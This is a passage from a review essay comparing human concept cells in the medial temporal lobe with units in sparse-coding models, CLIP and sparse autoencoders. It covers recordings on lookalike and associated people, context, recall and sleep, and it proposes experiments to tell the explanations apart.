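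Waydo and Koch's model comes closest to this behaviour among the artificial models, because its prior favours activations near 0 or 1. In LCA with the usual penalty, a unit's activation varies with how well the input matches the unit's pattern, and even with the picture's contrast.

In *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Valdez and colleagues found that more neurons coded several objects than coded only one. Medical Xpress (2015) describes the resulting view of recognition, in which thousands of neurons each contribute a small response, so losing some would make almost no difference.

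This disagreement is partly about which responses to count. The 2005 study's criterion of five standard deviations excludes the small responses that a distributed code depends on. In Waydo's recordings, the choice of measure changed the estimated sparseness more than tenfold. Resistance to damage does not settle the question either, because even Waydo's sparse code would use millions of neurons for each object. Kim and colleagues' autoencoder, with nearly half of its joint units active, would predict a distributed code, as would CLIP for the many people it recognises without a unit of their own.

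In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that some neurons respond to several people because those people look alike. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and analysed 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. They also ran the photographs through a face-recognition network and used its activations to arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together.

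Of the 1,577 neurons, 155 distinguished between people. Fifty-three of them responded to one person and 102 to several, with an average of about 2.5. Of those 102 neurons, 42 responded only to people within a single region of the map. These neurons responded about equally to celebrities the patient did and did not know.

The best evidence for this region code comes from recordings of some of the same neurons while patients looked at photographs of strangers. For 26 neurons, the region included some of these strangers. These neurons fired more for strangers inside their region than for those outside it, as predicted, but the difference was only 0.18 standard deviations.

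When a neuron responds to two people, it is hard to tell whether the cause is their similar appearance or their association with each other. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes an Aniston neuron that also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, which could reflect either. In Cao and colleagues' study, patients' ratings of how alike two celebrities looked correlated at 0.40 with their ratings of how closely associated the two were. Of the 62 neurons the researchers classified, 16 had responses explained only by appearance, six only by association, 21 by both and 19 by neither.

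Cao and colleagues see the region code as a step towards concept cells, and the timing of the responses fits this view. The response came after about 264 milliseconds in neurons that responded to similar-looking people, 387 milliseconds in those that responded to related people, and 438 milliseconds in those that responded to a single person.

Their criterion for a response was much looser than in the 2005 study. A neuron first had to pass a test at the 5% level, which about 79 of 1,577 neurons would pass by chance. It then counted as responding to anyone who evoked firing at least two standard deviations above its average for all 50 people. With random variation alone, about one person in 50 would exceed that threshold, so some of the responses to extra people may be noise. The experiment also did not test responses to names, so it does not show how many of the 155 neurons were concept cells.

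Even with this criterion, the average celebrity evoked a response in only about 0.4% of the neurons, so a region code can also be sparse. Sparse coding of pictures without names would predict such a code, because people who look alike share a unit when the dictionary is too small, and a stranger who resembles them would also activate it. Adding names, as Kim and colleagues did, favours units for individuals. Their network could contain feature units in the lower layers and units for people in the joint layer.

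### Associated people and changes of context

Concept cells sometimes respond to people who are related but look nothing alike. Rey, Gori and colleagues estimate that a neuron responding to Bill Clinton has about a 4% chance of also responding to Hillary Clinton, but less than a 1% chance of also responding to the footballer Lionel Messi. They cite earlier work in which this chance rose quickly when patients learned a new association.

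Some CLIP units that respond to a person also respond to that person's associates. The Trump unit, for example, responded to Mike Pence, but more weakly than to Trump, whereas human neurons that respond to two associated people respond about equally strongly to both. Unit 326 could not learn such associations, because each training input contained one face and that person's name.

If a concept cell represents a person in general, it should respond equally in different situations. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this by teaching nine patients four short stories. Two stories involved one person and two involved another. One story, for example, described an encounter with the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls. In some sessions, places took the role of the people. Of 737 units, 33 responded more to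 one of the two people or places, and only one of these also distinguished between the two stories. Chance was 50% for both the person or place and the story, and a decoder using all the recorded neurons identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time.

Context had more effect when it changed what patients had to do. In Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?" told patients how to compare the next two pictures. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between pictures and 200 between questions. Seventy-three did both, about 12% of the neurons that distinguished between pictures. One responded to a hamburger, but most strongly when the patient had been asked about last seeing one. Only 50 neurons preferred particular combinations of picture and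 question.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. If 12% of all such neurons were sensitive to context, a sample of 33 would still have about an 8% chance of including no more than one context-sensitive neuron. Bausch and colleagues also used 300 trials per session, so they could detect smaller effects than a study that repeated each story 10 to 15 times. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports changes in neurons' representations between a spatial task and a memory task. Most concept cells therefore seem to respond to a person regardless of the story, but the task can influence some of them.

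### Recall, comparison and sleep

Concept cells can fire when no picture or name is presented. Niediek and colleagues had patients learn a story of 6 to 12 pictures and then name its contents in order from memory. In the five seconds before the correct picture appeared as feedback, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the patient was recalling the cells' preferred concept. In the experiment with Jackie Chan, the activity of the recorded neurons indicated whom the patient was about to name, starting about 2.5 seconds beforehand.

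Kim and colleagues' network can do a simpler task, which is to produce a name from a face by activating the joint unit. To do this, it needs part of the original input. With a blank input, every unit's drive in LCA is zero, so the best code has no active units. If two people appear in the same story but never in the same input, the network also forms no connection through which one could activate the other.

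Concept cells are also active during comparisons. In Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, patients saw two pictures in a row and answered questions such as which was bigger. One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. If a strawberry followed the tie, the neuron fired again during the strawberry picture when the patient had to compare the two, but not when the patient was counting red crosses or comparing the strawberry with something else.

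Of 61 concept cells, 33 behaved like this, and the second response came about 400 milliseconds later than the normal response to a preferred picture. The effect was clear when patients answered questions about meaning, but not when they compared the brightness of the pictures.

In LCA with a soft threshold, the final activations depend only on the current input, so a "tie" unit would not respond to a strawberry just because a tie came before it. A language model that processes images can use earlier parts of its input, so one of its units might behave like the human neuron. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same questions and pictures and recording its SAE units.

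Whether concept cells contribute to memory is harder to establish. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, asked 13 patients to memorise where pictures appeared on a nine-square grid. They adjusted the difficulty so that patients remembered about half the positions. In the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex, neurons that responded to a picture fired more when the patient later remembered its position.

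This might mean that stronger firing helps to form the memory. But the forgotten positions came from larger sets of pictures, and patients had reacted to them more slowly, so attention could have increased both the firing and the chance of remembering. The causal evidence is more direct for artificial units, because researchers can change a unit's activation and observe the effect. In LLaVA, such a change led the model to write a love poem about pencils.

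During sleep, concept cells for things in the same story tend to fire together. Niediek and colleagues examined their firing during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity, in the hippocampus in slow-wave sleep. The average correlation between the spike counts of two concept cells was 0.18, compared with 0.04 for two unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. However, the study included only 13 pairs of concept cells and did not compare them with concept cells for things outside the story.

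To test whether learning the story had linked the neurons, they used a larger group of selective neurons, most of them not classified as concept cells. Pairs that fired together more during recall also did so during later sleep, but had not differed significantly from other pairs before the experiment. Another of their analyses makes this evidence less convincing. Across pairs, the strength of the firing correlation during recall correlated at 0.20 with its strength during sleep and at 0.22 with its strength before the experiment. Only the sleep result was significant, but it came from about twice as many pairs.

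The cells did not fire in the order of the story. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, 11 of 28 pairs of cells fired in the order their concepts had appeared, when chance would give 14. In rats and mice, cells that represent places do repeat the order of a route during sleep. Niediek and colleagues suggest that concept cells cannot adapt to a new sequence in this way because each already has a fixed meaning. Kim and colleagues' model has no comparable stage after training, so it makes no prediction about sleep.

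### Why a resemblance does not identify the mechanism

Suppose that every difference above disappeared and an LCA unit responded exactly like the Halle Berry neuron. This would show that sparse coding can produce such responses, but the brain might still produce them in another way. How much the resemblance supports sparse coding (*S*) over an alternative (*A*) depends on how likely each was to produce concept-selective responses (*C*):

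$$\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(A\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(C\mid A)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(A)}$$

If the probability of observing concept cells were 0.9 under sparse coding and 0.8 under the alternative, observing them would multiply the odds in favour of sparse coding by only 1.125. These numbers are invented, but several alternatives produce similar units. CLIP learned such units from captions, without sparse coding. SAEs use a sparse code, but they often extract concepts from networks that learned without one. *Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks* reports that units responding to several examples of a concept develop through learning in a network with areas modelled on the brain's.

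A network can also come to resemble the visual cortex without sparse coding. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network that applies fixed edge filters in each layer and then keeps the principal components of the results. They trained it on 10,000 images without labels or a sparsity penalty. Volunteers looked at images from one end of a unit's range and chose which of two other groups matched them. They were right 87% of the time for this network, 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a network trained with labels on the full ImageNet collection. The features learned without labels also predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs better than the untrained network's features did.

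Principal components of raw image patches do not look much like the patterns cortical cells prefer, so the additional layers and the fixed filters matter. Passi and colleagues did not look for units that respond to individual people, so their network is an alternative explanation for visual features but not yet for concept cells.

The human recordings are good evidence for sparse coding in the sense that few neurons respond to any one picture. The term can also mean minimising a reconstruction error, with inhibition between neurons that have similar preferences, but the recordings are not evidence that the brain does either. Strong activations are also rare in CLIP, which was not trained to do either of these things.

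### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To test whether a neuron responds to a concept or to visual features, researchers could present four kinds of input: the name of the neuron's preferred person, a related person who looks different, an unrelated celebrity who looks similar, and a stranger who looks similar. A neuron with a region code should respond to both lookalikes but not to the name, whereas a concept cell should respond to the name and occasionally to the related person. Researchers could then teach the patient who the stranger is and check whether the neuron's response to the stranger changes.

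The Aniston neuron did not fire when she appeared with Brad Pitt, which hints at competition. LCA would behave this way if one of its units had learned a pattern for the couple, because that unit would account for Aniston's face and suppress the Aniston unit. But Pitt may also have drawn the patient's attention away from her. Pictures of Aniston with a stranger would help separate these explanations, since distraction should weaken the response whoever the second face belongs to, while competition from a couple unit should be much stronger with Pitt.

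Silencing a competing neuron would be a more direct test. In LCA, removing an active unit can activate a similar one, which would not happen in a feedforward network without inhibition between its units. Researchers can silence selected neurons in mice with light, so they could look for this effect between neurons that respond to similar objects. A positive result would support competition, but it would not show that the neurons reconstruct their input.

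Learning experiments could test whether neurons can link a face and a name that never appear together. Kim and colleagues' model requires the two to appear together, as does CLIP's training on images and captions. Researchers could teach patients some new people by showing the face and name together. For others, they could show the face first and later give only a description and a name, such as "the man with the red scarf was Peter". If the same neurons came to respond to the face and the name equally quickly in both cases, the two would not have to appear together to be linked.

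Researchers also need interventions to find out what concept cells do. The University of Bonn (2026) says an important next step after the work on pictures and questions is to disrupt the interaction between content and context neurons and see whether people then fail to retrieve the right memory or make the wrong decision.
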